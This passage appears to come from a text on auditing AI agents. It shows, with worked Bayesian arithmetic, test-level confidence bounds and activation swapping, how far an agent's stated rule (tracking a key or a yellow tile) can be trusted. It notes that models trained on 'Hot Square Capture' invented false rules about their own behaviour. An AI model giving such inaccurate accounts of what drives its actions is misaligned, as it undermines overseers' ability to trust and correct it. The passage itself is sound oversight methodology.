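Suppose an auditor has to decide whether an agent may play levels in which a wrong move is costly. The agent's stated theory is "The door opens when I hold the key." The auditor knows that the agent tracks either the key or the yellow tile and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that 95% of key agents would give this theory, as would 90% of tile agents, because it is the obvious thing to say about a door. After reading the sentence, the auditor should put the probability that the agent tracks the key at

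0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The sentence has hardly changed the auditor's estimate. Next, the auditor runs one level with the key and the tile in opposite corners, and the agent goes to the key. If key agents do this 98% of the time and tile agents 5% of the time, the probability becomes

(0.51 × 0.98) ÷ (0.51 × 0.98 + 0.49 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

An odd theory can be more informative than a sensible one. Suppose 8% of tile agents and 1% of key agents would say "The door opens after I step on a yellow tile." An auditor who considered the two kinds of agent equally likely before reading that sentence should now put the probability that the agent tracks the tile at 8 ÷ (8 + 1), or about 89%. This inference works only if agents rarely invent odd theories, but the models trained on Hot Square Capture did invent false rules.

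Testing one level isn't enough to support an important decision. If the agent fetches the key in all 20 of 20 randomly chosen levels of this kind, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 14% of such levels. With 60 successes out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. These limits don't apply to other kinds of level, such as one with two keys. The auditor should also write down what the theory predicts before each run, because almost any move can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

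Testing on new levels also won't reveal every difference, such as whether the agent tracks that it holds the key or that the key is gone from the floor. An auditor with access to the activations can swap them to test whether the network acts on a particular variable, and a natural language autoencoder may help the auditor choose which variable to test. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish for executed, consulted and reported theories.

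| The theory is | The text alone can establish | New test cases can establish | Activations can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| executed | what the planner will do, if it makes every move | whether the rule is true of new levels, and whether the moves really come from the planner | why the language model wrote this rule |
| consulted | what the agent could read when it moved | whether changing the rule changes the move | whether the network computes "has the key" and acts on it |
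| reported | what the agent says when asked | whether the rule predicts its moves | whether the answer and the move draw on the same internal state |

The first column applies only when the auditor has the whole program or the complete notes, not just one sentence from them. None of its entries shows that the rule is true of the game, so the auditor has to check that against the game's code or by playing. For models with private weights, outsiders can use the last column only if the company gives them access.
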